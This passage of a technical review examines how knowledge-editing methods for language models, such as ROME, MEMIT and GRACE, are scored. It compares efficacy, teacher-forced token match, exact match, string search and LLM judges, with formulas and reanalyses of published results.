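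$$\text{ineffectiveness} = -\log p_{\text{post-edit}}(o^* \mid s, r).$$

A positive correlation between the two means that targets which were less probable before the edit tended to stay less probable after it.

Ge and colleagues applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to each of GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They also built a dataset, HierarchyData, from 99 chains of categories such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain gives one specific edit and one abstract edit. In this example, the specific edit makes the British Shorthair a kind of dog, and the abstract edit makes the cat a kind of plant. The four editors were fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

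| Editor | CounterFact, GPT-2 Large | CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | CounterFact, GPT-J | HierarchyData, GPT-2 Large | HierarchyData, GPT-2 XL | HierarchyData, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.482 | 0.158 | 0.204 | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.454 |
| LoRA | 0.236 | 0.324 | 0.203 | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.755 |
| ROME | 0.288 | 0.259 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.078 |
| MEMIT | 0.640 | 0.486 | 0.076 | 0.575 | 0.381 | −0.019 |

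The paper's abstract calls the relationship strong, which fits the results for fine-tuning and LoRA on HierarchyData but not most of the CounterFact results. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a straight line explains. This share is 41% for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large but 0.4% for ROME on GPT-J. The median CounterFact correlation is about 0.25, or 6% of the variance. All twelve CounterFact correlations are statistically significant, but with 2,000 edits a correlation of about 0.044 is enough for significance.

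Differences between the editors may explain part of the spread. ROME first searches for an internal vector that makes the target likely, then changes the weights so that the edited layer returns exactly this vector for the subject. A less probable target may need a larger change to the vector, but the layer still returns it in full. MEMIT balances new facts against those already stored, so it may only partly achieve the change that a less probable target needs. This would fit the GPT-2 results, where MEMIT's correlations are clearly higher than ROME's, but it does not explain why both editors' correlations are close to zero on GPT-J.

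A correlation also does not measure how many edits failed. If an editor raised every target to a probability between 0.90 and 0.99, with the originally rarest ones at the lower end, the correlation would be high, yet greedy decoding would produce every target. Another editor could have the same correlation because its rare targets stay below 0.01. Ge and colleagues measured only probabilities, and they acknowledge that they did not question the edited models to see whether the knowledge had changed. Their results therefore do not show whether the models would state the new facts when generating text.

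The comparison of specific and abstract edits is the closest their study comes to testing plausible against implausible targets. Abstract edits had significantly higher pre-edit surprisal than specific edits in all three models, but after editing they were significantly less probable in only three of the twelve combinations of model and editor (MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and ROME on GPT-2 XL). For fine-tuning and LoRA on the GPT-2 models, the one-sided tests gave p-values between 0.96 and 0.99, which suggests that the abstract edits were, if anything, slightly easier, even though these combinations had the highest correlations. Surprisal apparently predicted which edits would go badly within each group without making the more surprising group harder overall.

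Ge and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the probability of the original answer and the result. This may be because the original answer in CounterFact often has a low probability, so the model's most probable answer may be some other word. A tester who wants to know how much an edit must raise the target's probability should therefore record the model's actual top choice.

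*Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, looks at which parts of the smallest GPT-2 model most resist editing. The researchers extracted circuits, subsets of the weights that can perform a task on their own, and fine-tuned either a circuit containing half of the weights or the other half. The circuit gave the original answers a higher probability before the edit, and the new answers a lower probability afterwards, than the other half did. This fits the idea that weights which encode the old fact more strongly are harder to overwrite. Since the rest of the weights were set to zero during these edits, the result may not apply to editing the whole model, which worked better than editing either half.

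### Whether false targets can stand in for real corrections

Most people who edit a deployed model will want to correct a mistake, so a test built on false facts may make editing look harder than it usually is. Shi and colleagues describe Multi-CounterFact as an unnatural setting and its targets as artificial errors. A true correction often agrees with other facts in the training data. A model that names the wrong prime minister has probably still been trained on text that describes Boris Johnson as a British politician. By contrast, an edit that makes medicine Pierre Curie's field contradicts the training data about his work in physics.

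Mitchell and colleagues defend their invented targets, such as the false birthplace for Ursula K. Le Guin, by using MEND to correct some real errors. They found that it worked reliably and take this as a sign that their generated targets are reasonable proxies for real edits. However, they print only a few examples from T5 models and give no success rate. In one example, the model learned that Michael Jackson recorded *Thriller* but then also named him as the band behind *Back in Black*. The defence also concerns targets that another model had generated as plausible, so it does not necessarily extend to CounterFact, where Meng and colleagues chose targets for their low scores.

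False targets are also more practical, because a tester can create as many as needed and control their type and length, while real errors differ from model to model and disappear as models improve. With a true target, it can be hard to tell whether the edit taught the model the fact or only helped it recall something from training.

The available comparisons do not show that false targets are harder. Under the same scoring rule, Yang and colleagues found that edits correcting real errors in QAEdit succeeded less often than CounterFact edits, averaging 39% against 56%. This gap may depend more on which answers are used than on whether they are true. The answer to a real question can be an obscure name such as "Horacio Coppola", whereas CounterFact repeats a small set of common objects. Shi and colleagues also tested both true and false targets, and most editors scored higher on the false ones.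 But their scoring rule was more lenient for false targets, which only had to rank above the true answer, not be the model's top choice. Fine-tuning, for example, scored 69.6% on true targets and 99.4% on false ones, and there is no way to know how much of this gap comes from the scoring.

A fairer comparison would pair each true target with a false one of the same type, length and pre-edit surprisal, and score both the same way. If the false targets still failed more often, conflict with the model's other knowledge would be a likely cause. This conflict might appear only under further questioning, so testing the edit prompt alone could miss it.

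### Targets in the model's own words

True or false, most targets come from outside the model, either from a dataset's answer key or from another model. Their wording can therefore add surprisal that has nothing to do with the new fact. *In-Context Editing* (2024) describes a related problem for fine-tuning. Training on a single target treats the right output as a one-hot distribution, which gives one string a probability of 1 and every other string 0. The training loss is the KL divergence from this distribution to the model's own, and it reduces to

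$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta_{y} \,\|\, p) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

Before the first training step, the loss equals the pre-edit surprisal of the target $y$. It reaches zero only when the model gives $y$ a probability of 1, so training keeps raising that probability even after $y$ has become the most likely output. According to *In-Context Editing*, this often leads to overfitting and unnatural or repetitive text. The paper proposes learning from "self-induced distributions" instead, as its subtitle indicates.

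A tester can use the same idea to write better targets. The tester puts the new fact in the prompt, has the unedited model answer the question, and uses that answer as the edit target. The tester removes the fact from the prompt before editing. The resulting target expresses the new fact in the model's usual style and at its usual length.

The method also gives a way to separate wording from content. Let $c$ be a sentence that states the new fact. Then

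$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log p(y \mid c, x)}_{\text{surprisal with the fact supplied}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)}}_{\text{reduction due to the fact}}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "The prime minister is Boris Johnson" has a surprisal of 5 without the fact and 1 with it, while "BORIS JOHNSON!!!" has a surprisal of 18 without the fact and 14 with it. Supplying the fact lowers the surprisal by 4 in both cases, so the two targets require a similar change in content. The 13-point gap between them comes from the capitals and exclamation marks.

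The split is only approximate. If the prompt claims that a cat is a kind of plant, the model may still call it an animal, and the surprisal will stay high for reasons other than style. Self-generated targets can also be too easy if the tester takes them from the model's ordinary predictions without supplying a new fact. Many zsRE targets were probably too easy as well.

### Grouping results by pre-edit surprisal

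Testers should report edit success separately for targets of different pre-edit surprisal, because a single average depends heavily on which targets they chose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two editors each make 300 edits, divided equally among three groups.

| Probability of the target before the edit | Surprisal | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | Below 2.3 | 99% | 90% |
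| 0.001 to 0.1 | 2.3 to 6.9 | 95% | 88% |
| Below 0.001 | Above 6.9 | 70% | 86% |
| All edits | | 88% | 88% |

The two editors have the same overall score, although Editor B is much better on rare targets. If 60% of the edits had come from the easiest group and only 10% from the hardest, Editor A would have scored 95% and Editor B 89%. A tester could then have judged A the better editor without noticing its weakness on rare targets.

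To make such a table, a tester computes the surprisal of every target on the unedited model, using the test's prompt format, and fixes the group boundaries before making any edits. Targets that the unedited model already generates under the chosen decoding rule go into a separate group, which does not count towards edit success. Targets of very different lengths also need separate tables, because otherwise long ordinary sentences are grouped with short, unlikely answers. For tests with greedy decoding, it also helps to report the largest value of $\ln(q/p)$ over the target's tokens, where $p$ is the probability of the target token and $q$ is the probability of the most probable other token at that position.

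Surprisal depends on the model, so the same edit can fall into different groups for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A comparison between models should therefore include the number of edits in each group. Small groups give unreliable success rates. Even with 100 edits, a 90% success rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

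## Scoring short answers

Researchers score short answers by at least five different rules, and the same edited model can pass under one and fail under another. Efficacy and teacher-forced token match need only the model's probabilities. Exact match, string search and LLM judges score text the model has generated.

### Five rules and how each goes wrong

Efficacy, the usual score for CounterFact, checks whether the edited model gives the new answer $y'$ a higher probability than the old answer $y^{\circ}$:

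$$\mathbb{1}\{p(y' \mid x) > p(y^{\circ} \mid x)\}.$$

This rule can count an edit as a success even when greedy decoding gives neither the new answer nor the old one. This happens if, for example, the new answer has a probability of 0.02, the old one 0.01 and some third answer 0.30. The rule can also fail an edit that works. If the new answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, its total probability is 0.30. A one-token old answer at 0.35 is more probable, although greedy decoding would write the new answer.

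Teacher-forced token match is the share of target tokens that are the model's top choice when the tester supplies the correct earlier ones:

$$\mathrm{TokenAcc}(x, y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left\{y_t = \arg\max_v p(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right\}.$$

A four-token name with a wrong first token can still score 3/4. Names are especially likely to get this kind of partial credit. The unedited model in the running example already predicts "Johnson" after "Boris", so it scores 1/2 on the target "Boris Johnson".

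To measure exact match, the tester has the model generate its own answer with greedy decoding and compares it with the target. Some testers require the whole output to equal the target, and others only require the output to begin with it. Both versions reject correct answers that are worded differently. If 60 of 100 answers are just the target, 25 are correct full sentences and 15 are wrong, exact match is 0.60 even though 85 answers are correct.

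A string search accepts any output that contains the target. It would pass those full sentences, but it would also pass wrong answers that happen to mention the target, and these false matches become more common as outputs get longer. If a wrong answer has a 1% chance of mentioning the target at each token, an editor with a true success rate of 50% scores 59% on 20-token outputs and 74% on 64-token outputs.

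An LLM judge receives the question, the target and the output, and decides whether the output is right. It can recognise a paraphrase, but its mistakes can badly distort the reported success rate when few outputs are right. If 5% of the outputs are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the reported success rate is about 14%.

For the target "Boris Johnson", the text-based rules sort some possible outputs as follows:

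| Output | Begins with target | Equals target | Contains target | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Boris Johnson" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It is Boris Johnson" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Johnson" | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Theresa May, whom Boris Johnson hopes to replace" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Boris Johnson lost the vote, so it is still Theresa May" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Boris Johnson Boris Johnson Boris Johnson" | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on whether repetition counts as an error |

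### Why teacher forcing inflates scores

The Wikitext test uses teacher forcing and requires every token to match. Its scores are no higher than greedy decoding would give. For any target, ignoring ties, every token is the top choice under teacher forcing if and only if the greedy output starts with the whole target.

To prove it, let $g_1, g_2, \dots$ be the greedy output, so that

$$g_t = \arg\max_v p(v \mid x, g_1, \dots, g_{t-1}).$$

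If each $y_t$ is the top choice after $x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, then $g_1 = y_1$, and agreement on the first $t-1$ tokens implies $g_t = y_t$. By induction, the greedy output starts with $y_1, \dots, y_n$. For the converse, assume that the greedy output starts with the target. The text before each position is then $x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$, and $y_t = g_t$ is the top choice after it. (If two tokens share the highest probability, the result depends on how the software breaks the tie.)

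The inflation therefore comes from averaging over tokens. Let $A$ be the average token match over a set of edits with $n$-token targets, and let $S$ be the share of edits with every token right. A failed edit has at least one wrong token, so it scores at most $(n-1)/n$, and

$$A \le S + (1-S)\,\frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad 1 - n(1-A) \le S \le A.$$

If targets are four tokens long and average token accuracy is 0.90, the share of fully correct answers could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90, and with an average of 0.75 it could be as low as zero.

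Averaging over tokens makes almost no difference on CounterFact but can make a large one on zsRE, where most targets have more than one token. In samples of 3,000 edits, *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) found that 77.1% of zsRE targets had more than one token, against 1.3% of CounterFact targets. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scored an unedited GPT-J on zsRE in two ways. The model got 27.8% of the target tokens right under teacher forcing, but only 6.6% of its generated answers contained a target. The choice of score matters little for an editor that gets nearly everything right. On zsRE edits with multi-token targets, Jeong and colleagues' own editor scored 99.85% by token and 99.61% when every token had to match.

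Neither teacher forcing nor checking the first $n$ tokens of the greedy output measures anything the model writes after the target.

### Near-perfect scores under a stricter test

Yang and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They drew the QAEdit questions from Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one. They tested six editors on three models, starting each edit from an unedited copy of the model, and scored the results in two ways.

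| Choice | Usual editing test | Question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question | The question after an instruction to answer it |
| Earlier tokens | The correct ones | The model's own |
| End of the answer | The length of the target | A stop signal, such as a full stop or a new line |
| Score | Share of matching tokens | Verdict of an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini |

The success rates on the edit prompts were as follows. FT-M is fine-tuning on the full target answer. MEND does not work with Llama-3-8b's architecture.

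| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat, usual | Llama-2-7b-chat, QA | Mistral-7b, usual | Mistral-7b, QA | Llama-3-8b, usual | Llama-3-8b, QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.560 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.903 | 0.544 | – | – |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.845 | 0.555 | 0.987 | 0.691 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.967 | 0.649 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.991 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.018 |
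| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.979 | 0.024 | 0.910 | 0.121 |

Yang and colleagues highlight an average of 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% on the usual tests, but the 38.5% is for Llama-2-7b-chat alone. Over all three models, the average on QAEdit falls from 95.6% to 38.9%. The two memory-based editors, GRACE and WISE, pull down both the 38.5% and the 38.9% considerably. Without them, the average for Llama-2-7b-chat is 52%, still far below 96%.

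When only the test changed, the average over all models and editors fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. The new questions are therefore not the main cause of the drop.

The usual test is sometimes stricter, though. On CounterFact paraphrases, five of the 17 combinations of model and editor scored higher on the question-answering test, including ROME on Llama-3-8b, which rose from 0.422 to 0.491. This is probably because the usual test stops at the length of the target, which in CounterFact is nearly always one token. If the target is "Rome", a model that writes "the city of Rome" fails at its first word, but a judge reading the whole phrase can accept it.

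### Changing one setting at a time

To separate the four choices, Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions and varied the settings individually. Their results can be arranged as a path from the usual test to the question-answering test, with one change per row:

| Setting | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
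| Model continues from its own tokens | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
| LLM judge replaces token match | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Model writes until it stops | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| Prompt includes an instruction | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

On this path, the stopping rule accounts for most of the drop in scores. It cuts ROME's score from 0.954 to 0.478 and FT-M's by 80 points. Removing teacher forcing lowers the score by at most 4 points for every editor except WISE, and the judge lowers it by at most 7.

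The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. With the instruction already in the prompt, the stopping rule lowers ROME's score from 0.783 to 0.556, a drop of 23 points instead of 48. Removing teacher forcing, so that the model has to continue from its own tokens, has a larger effect when the instruction is present. FT-M then falls from 0.937 to 0.800, and GRACE from 0.412 to 0.036. Yang and colleagues attribute these drops to error propagation, since one wrong token leads the model to further wrong ones. This explanation is correct but incomplete. Both scores are averages over tokens, so the editors lose only partial credit. At most 3.6% of GRACE's answers can have been fully correct, and by the proof above, that share is the same with and without teacher forcing.

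GRACE's near-zero scores on the question-answering test also need a different explanation from the one in the paper. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline of GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text after a right answer. This fits WISE, which scored 0.482 with the instruction when they cut the output at the length of the target, and 0.108 when they didn't. But GRACE scored only 0.003 with the instruction even on the shortened output, so it rarely gave a right answer in the first place. GRACE stores each edit with the model's internal activations for the edit prompt, and the added instruction probably changes those activations too much for GRACE to find the edit. Mitchell and colleagues' simple cache failed in a similar way on shortened Wikitext passages.

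The last row seems to use the same settings as the full question-answering test, but ROME scored 0.691 on Llama-3-8b there and 0.556 here. The standard error with 3,000 questions is only about one percentage point, so the settings or the choice of questions probably differ in some way. This discrepancy limits how precisely these scores can be interpreted.

### Whether the unedited model also runs on

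An edited model that keeps writing after giving the answer may only be doing what the original model did. Yang and colleagues' comparison of stopping rules does not include the unedited Llama-3-8b, so it cannot show directly how much of the loss comes from the edits.

The extra text may come from the original model. An edit target such as "Horacio Coppola" contains no stop signal, so unless the tester adds one, the edit does not train the model to end there. Unedited models also tend not to give bare answers. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) found that "the" was the first token of an unedited LLaMA3's response to zsRE questions 4,902 times in a dataset of about 19,000 records. Asked which airport China United Airlines is part of, the model may reply in a full sentence instead of just naming an airport. With the same edits and natural stopping, the instruction in Yang and colleagues' prompt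 raised FT-M's score from 0.202 to 0.528, so much of the extra text depends on how the tester asks.

The original model's habits cannot explain the whole loss, because the editors lost such different shares of their correct answers. Without the instruction, about 50% of ROME's correct answers stayed correct after the change to natural stopping (0.478 out of 0.954), as did 52% of MEMIT's. The shares were about 30% for GRACE, 20% for FT-M and 7% for WISE. These figures assume that an answer that was wrong at the length of the target stayed wrong. All five editors were tested on the same model and questions, so a shared habit should have led to similar losses. At least GRACE, FT-M and WISE seem to make the problem worse, while the loss of about half for ROME and MEMIT could be mostly due to habit.

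Jeong and colleagues' results also suggest that the editor affects how often outputs continue past the target. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct and let the model write freely on 500 of the edit prompts. They cut each output at the first full stop or new line and passed it only if the remaining text equalled the target. With AlphaEdit, 66.6% of outputs passed. Its token match on all 3,000 edits was 80.3%, and nearly all the targets are single tokens, so about 80% of its greedy outputs should have started with the target. The gap is larger than sampling error, so roughly one in six of the outputs that started with the target probably continued past it. With KLOD, Jeong and colleagues' own fine-tuning method, 99.6% of outputs passed and the token match was 99.7%, so its outputs hardly ever continued past the target.

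A control would show how much of the drop comes from the edits. The tester takes questions that the unedited model answers correctly and scores its outputs twice, once cut to the length of the target and once at the natural stop, using the same prompt as in the main test. If 55% of the right answers were still scored as right at the natural stop, the model's usual way of generating text would be enough to lower ROME's 0.954 to about 0.52. The edits would then account for only about 5 points of the 48-point drop.

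### A thousand edits in a row

In use, a model accumulates corrections over time, so Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence without resetting the model. On the question-answering test, FT-M kept 53% of the edits on Llama-2-7b-chat, 45% on Mistral-7b and 23% on Llama-3-8b. WISE kept between 6% and 20%, and no other editor kept more than 2.2% on any model. Yang and colleagues give 9.3% as the average for the editors other than FT-M, but this figure matches the average with FT-M included, and the average without it is about 3%.

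The usual test also missed part of this failure. On Llama-2-7b-chat, WISE scored 80% on the usual test after 1,000 edits, but 20% on the question-answering test. ROME, MEMIT and MEND failed both tests. MEND scored zero, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its editor network having been trained to change the original model, which is no longer the same model after some edits.

When edits are scored also matters. Yang and colleagues split 100 questions into five batches, edited them into Llama-3-8b with MEMIT, and rescored every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch's reliability started high but fell quickly as more edits were made, and later batches started with lower reliability. A tester who scores each edit only right after making it would miss the first batch's decline.

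Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best with all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but hurt FT-M, which did best with one edit at a time. Neither editor reached 30% on Llama-3-8b after 1,000 edits at any batch size.

KLOD reached 99.6% after 3,000 edits, but on an easier task, so its score does not clearly reverse these results. Jeong and colleagues trained on all the edits together, in shuffled batches, for 25 rounds, so no edit had to survive later ones that the editor had not yet seen. CounterFact's targets are also much shorter and more familiar than QAEdit's.

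### Rankings that change with the rule

A generous rule is harmful mainly because it raises some editors' scores more than others, as Park and colleagues' results show. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-Instruct (8 billion parameters) in batches of 100, using only facts that the model already got right. They scored the edits both by efficacy and by whether every target token was the top choice. SUIT is their method and is related to AlphaEdit. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer, and PMET and NSE are other locate-then-edit methods.

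| Editor (LLaMA3, 1,000 edits) | Efficacy | Every token the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| SUIT | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| FT-L | 93.0% | 9.9% |
| MEMIT | 90.8% | 76.2% |
| NSE | 83.7% | 1.4% |
| PMET | 82.7% | 56.6% |
| MEND | 52.7% | 0.0% |

FT-L scores slightly higher than MEMIT on efficacy, but MEMIT succeeds nearly eight times as often when edits are scored by greedy output. NSE makes the new answer more probable than the old one in most cases, but the model almost never outputs it, which is the same failure as in the example with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30. The two best editors rank the same under both rules.

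Another weakness of efficacy is that a score of 50% can mean the model no longer works at all. MEND scored 52.7%, but its edits had ruined the model, which scored zero on all six of Park and colleagues' general language benchmarks. Such a model assigns probabilities more or less at random, so the new answer gets a higher probability than the old one about half the time.

Pohl and colleagues compared three rules on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, making 16 edits at a time. Besides MEMIT and LoRA, they tested two editors that leave the weights alone and put new facts into the prompt. The in-context editor inserts all the edits, and the context retriever inserts the four that best match the question. The results for GPT-J on CounterFact were:

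| Rule | Context retriever | In-context | MEMIT | LoRA | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.614 |
| Teacher-forced token match | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.095 |
| Target found in 20 generated tokens | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first by efficacy, third by string search and last by token match. Pohl and colleagues write that it comes last under both of the other rules, but in their results LoRA scores lower on string search for both models. The research group that developed MEMIT also built CounterFact, and designed it for efficacy scoring, so papers that follow this custom will tend to favour MEMIT. The scores appear to pool edit prompts with prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose answers should stay the same. Pooling would explain why the unedited model scores 0.614, and it means that readers cannot tell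 from the table which kind of prompt causes the reversal.

Scoring errors can also change the ranking. On MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that combine several facts, the in-context editor beat the context retriever on token match with GPT-J, 0.345 to 0.330, but lost on string search, 0.198 to 0.213. Pohl and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the context retriever benefited from more accidental matches as the text got longer.

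One false match came from the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", where the target was Rome. The model wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament, then began a new paragraph with his birth in Rome, which the search counted as a success. In another case, the model correctly answered "Lithium", but the search missed it because the target had a lowercase "l". The search scored the answer as right only because "lithium" appeared a sentence later. In the sample, false matches started to increase beyond about 30 tokens, while the search missed few right answers once the output had at least 10. A limit of 20 to 30 tokens is therefore sensible for string search.

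### Rules still in use in 2026

Researchers still use teacher forcing despite criticism of it. Jeong and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' finding that it can overestimate success, but they use teacher-forced token match for their main results and call it the standard protocol. Under this rule, an unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct already scores 26.0% on zsRE. They put their exact-match test of free-running text in an appendix and apply it only to CounterFact, where averaging over tokens hardly matters. Similarly, Park and colleagues (2025) require every token to match on CounterFact but give partial credit on zsRE, where most targets have several tokens.

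*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also from 2026, uses string search instead. Two papers are too few to show how common each rule is, but their difference means that readers of recent work still have to check which rule was used to calculate a success rate.

The choice of scoring rule made little difference to Jeong and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning methods. On paraphrased CounterFact prompts, KLOD scored 47.4% by token match and 48.0% by exact match, and its two closest competitors scored higher under both rules. AlphaEdit had the highest token-match score of these methods, 59.4%, but its exact-match score was 52.2%, lower than those of both competitors. With 500 outputs, these differences are close to the margin of error.

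### Checking a judge against human labels

LLM judges avoid many of the errors of string matching, but different judges can apply different rules. Yang and colleagues instructed their judge to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, so "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" written three times fails. Pohl and colleagues asked whether the first answer was correct, so the same output passes. Part of the loss from natural stopping in Yang and colleagues' experiments depends on their instruction about repeated answers. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by asking for two verdicts, one on whether the first answer is right and one on whether the rest repeats or contradicts it.

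The judge also needs to be told that the target answer may be false. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, a judge that relies on its own knowledge will reject the answer that the edit should produce. Pohl and colleagues told their judges to assume that the new answer was correct.

Pohl and colleagues then compared two judges and a string search with human ratings of GPT-J's outputs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the human raters in 90% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, and string search agreed in 88% to 92%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model agreed in only 63% to 76%, so replacing string search with a weak judge would have made the scores less accurate. The sample had only 200 examples, and they chose three quarters of them because some editor's first match came late in a long output, so the percentages may differ for an ordinary mix of outputs.

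A judge's rate of agreement with humans is not enough on its own to correct a score, because it does not show whether the judge's errors raise or lower the score. For example, when half the outputs are right and the judge agrees with humans on 90% of all outputs, the measured success rate is 60% if every error is a false acceptance and 40% if every error is a false rejection.

A tester therefore needs two numbers. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity, $c$, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. If $\pi$ is the true success rate, the judge accepts $s\pi$ of all outputs correctly and $(1-c)(1-\pi)$ by mistake, so the observed rate is

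$$r = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \pi = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

With an observed rate of 0.60, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90,

$$\pi = \frac{0.60 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.50}{0.85} \approx 0.59.$$

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In 1,000 outputs, the judge rejects about 29 of the 588 correct ones and accepts about 41 of the 412 incorrect ones. If the observed rate were 0.20, the same judge's errors would no longer cancel, and the corrected rate would be 0.12.

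To estimate $s$ and $c$, the tester draws a random sample of outputs and has at least two people label them without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the editor. The labels also bring uncertainty of their own. If the tester has $N$ judged outputs, and people have labelled $n_1$ right and $n_0$ wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N} + \frac{\pi^2 s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 c(1-c)}{n_0}}.$$

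With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the example's result is 0.59, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Treating the judge as perfect would understate that margin as 3 points.

Published scores sometimes put a limit on a judge's error rate. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Yang and colleagues' judge accepted only 1.2% of GRACE's outputs. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 would have accepted about 10% of them even if every one was wrong, so the true specificity on these outputs must have been close to 0.99 or higher. The judge also accepted all of FT-M's outputs when Yang and colleagues cut them to the length of the target, so it correctly accepted answers that repeated the target word for word. Neither case involves the hard outputs, in which a right answer comes with other text.

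A judge can also be more accurate on one editor's outputs than on another's, because editors produce different kinds of text. Suppose two editors each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 on both. If its specificity is 0.95 for the first editor but 0.80 for the second, whose wrong answers appear within long, plausible paragraphs, the observed success rates are 50% and 57.5%. Separate human labels for each editor are needed to show that this 7.5-point gap comes from the judge's errors.

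## Scoring long passages

The scoring rules for short answers do not work well for paragraphs. String search finds too many accidental mentions of the target, and almost no paragraph matches a reference word for word. Longer text is also more likely to contradict itself or drift to another subject.

### Fluency as lack of repetition

Meng and colleagues published two early automatic scores for longer text with ROME. For each CounterFact edit, they have the model continue prompts that involve the edited fact only indirectly. For an edit that moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, one of these prompts is "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by".

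One of the scores, fluency, is a weighted average of two entropies, one for the text's bigrams (two-word sequences) and one for its trigrams (three-word sequences). If $f_n(k)$ is the frequency of sequence $k$ as a share of all $n$-word sequences in the text, then

$$H_n = -\sum_k f_n(k)\log_2 f_n(k), \qquad \text{Fluency} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}H_2 + \frac{4}{3}H_3\right).$$

*Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives the weights of 2/3 and 4/3 but prints the weighted sum without the factor of 1/2 that would make it an average. The published scores fit the average better. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 626.6, which is 6.27 bits multiplied by 100, the entropy of about 77 equally frequent sequences. Without the factor of 1/2, the same score would correspond to only about nine sequences, far too few for ordinary text.

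A text that repeats one word, such as "baseball baseball baseball baseball", has only one distinct bigram, so its bigram entropy is 0 bits. A text with 100 equally frequent bigrams has an entropy of $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. Partial repetition has a smaller effect. If 80 of 100 bigrams are unique and the other 20 are all "medicine medicine", the entropy is still 5.78 bits.

*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints the trigram term with the opposite sign. With that sign, a text whose entropies are both 6.64 bits would score −4.43, and pure repetition would score higher, at 0. The sign must be a misprint, because the paper reports a score of 626.99 for unedited GPT-2 XL.

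Even with the right formula, the score depends on passage length. A passage of $N$ words has at most $N-1$ different bigrams, so 50 words without repetition score about 5.6 bits and 200 words about 7.6. This can make comparisons with the unedited model misleading. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 338.63 for unedited Qwen2.5 and 626.15 for the same model after a long series of AlphaEdit edits. Thousands of edits are unlikely to have improved the model's writing. Very short or repetitive outputs from the unedited model could produce such a low score, so a tester should also report the length of the passages.

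The fluency score also doesn't measure truth. If a passage about Glasgow never mentions Ankara, replacing every "Glasgow" with "Ankara" leaves all the frequencies unchanged, so a well-written paragraph that ignores the edit gets the same score as one that follows it. Random words would also score well. *See the Unseen* (2024) points out that higher fluency on this measure means a greater diversity of words.

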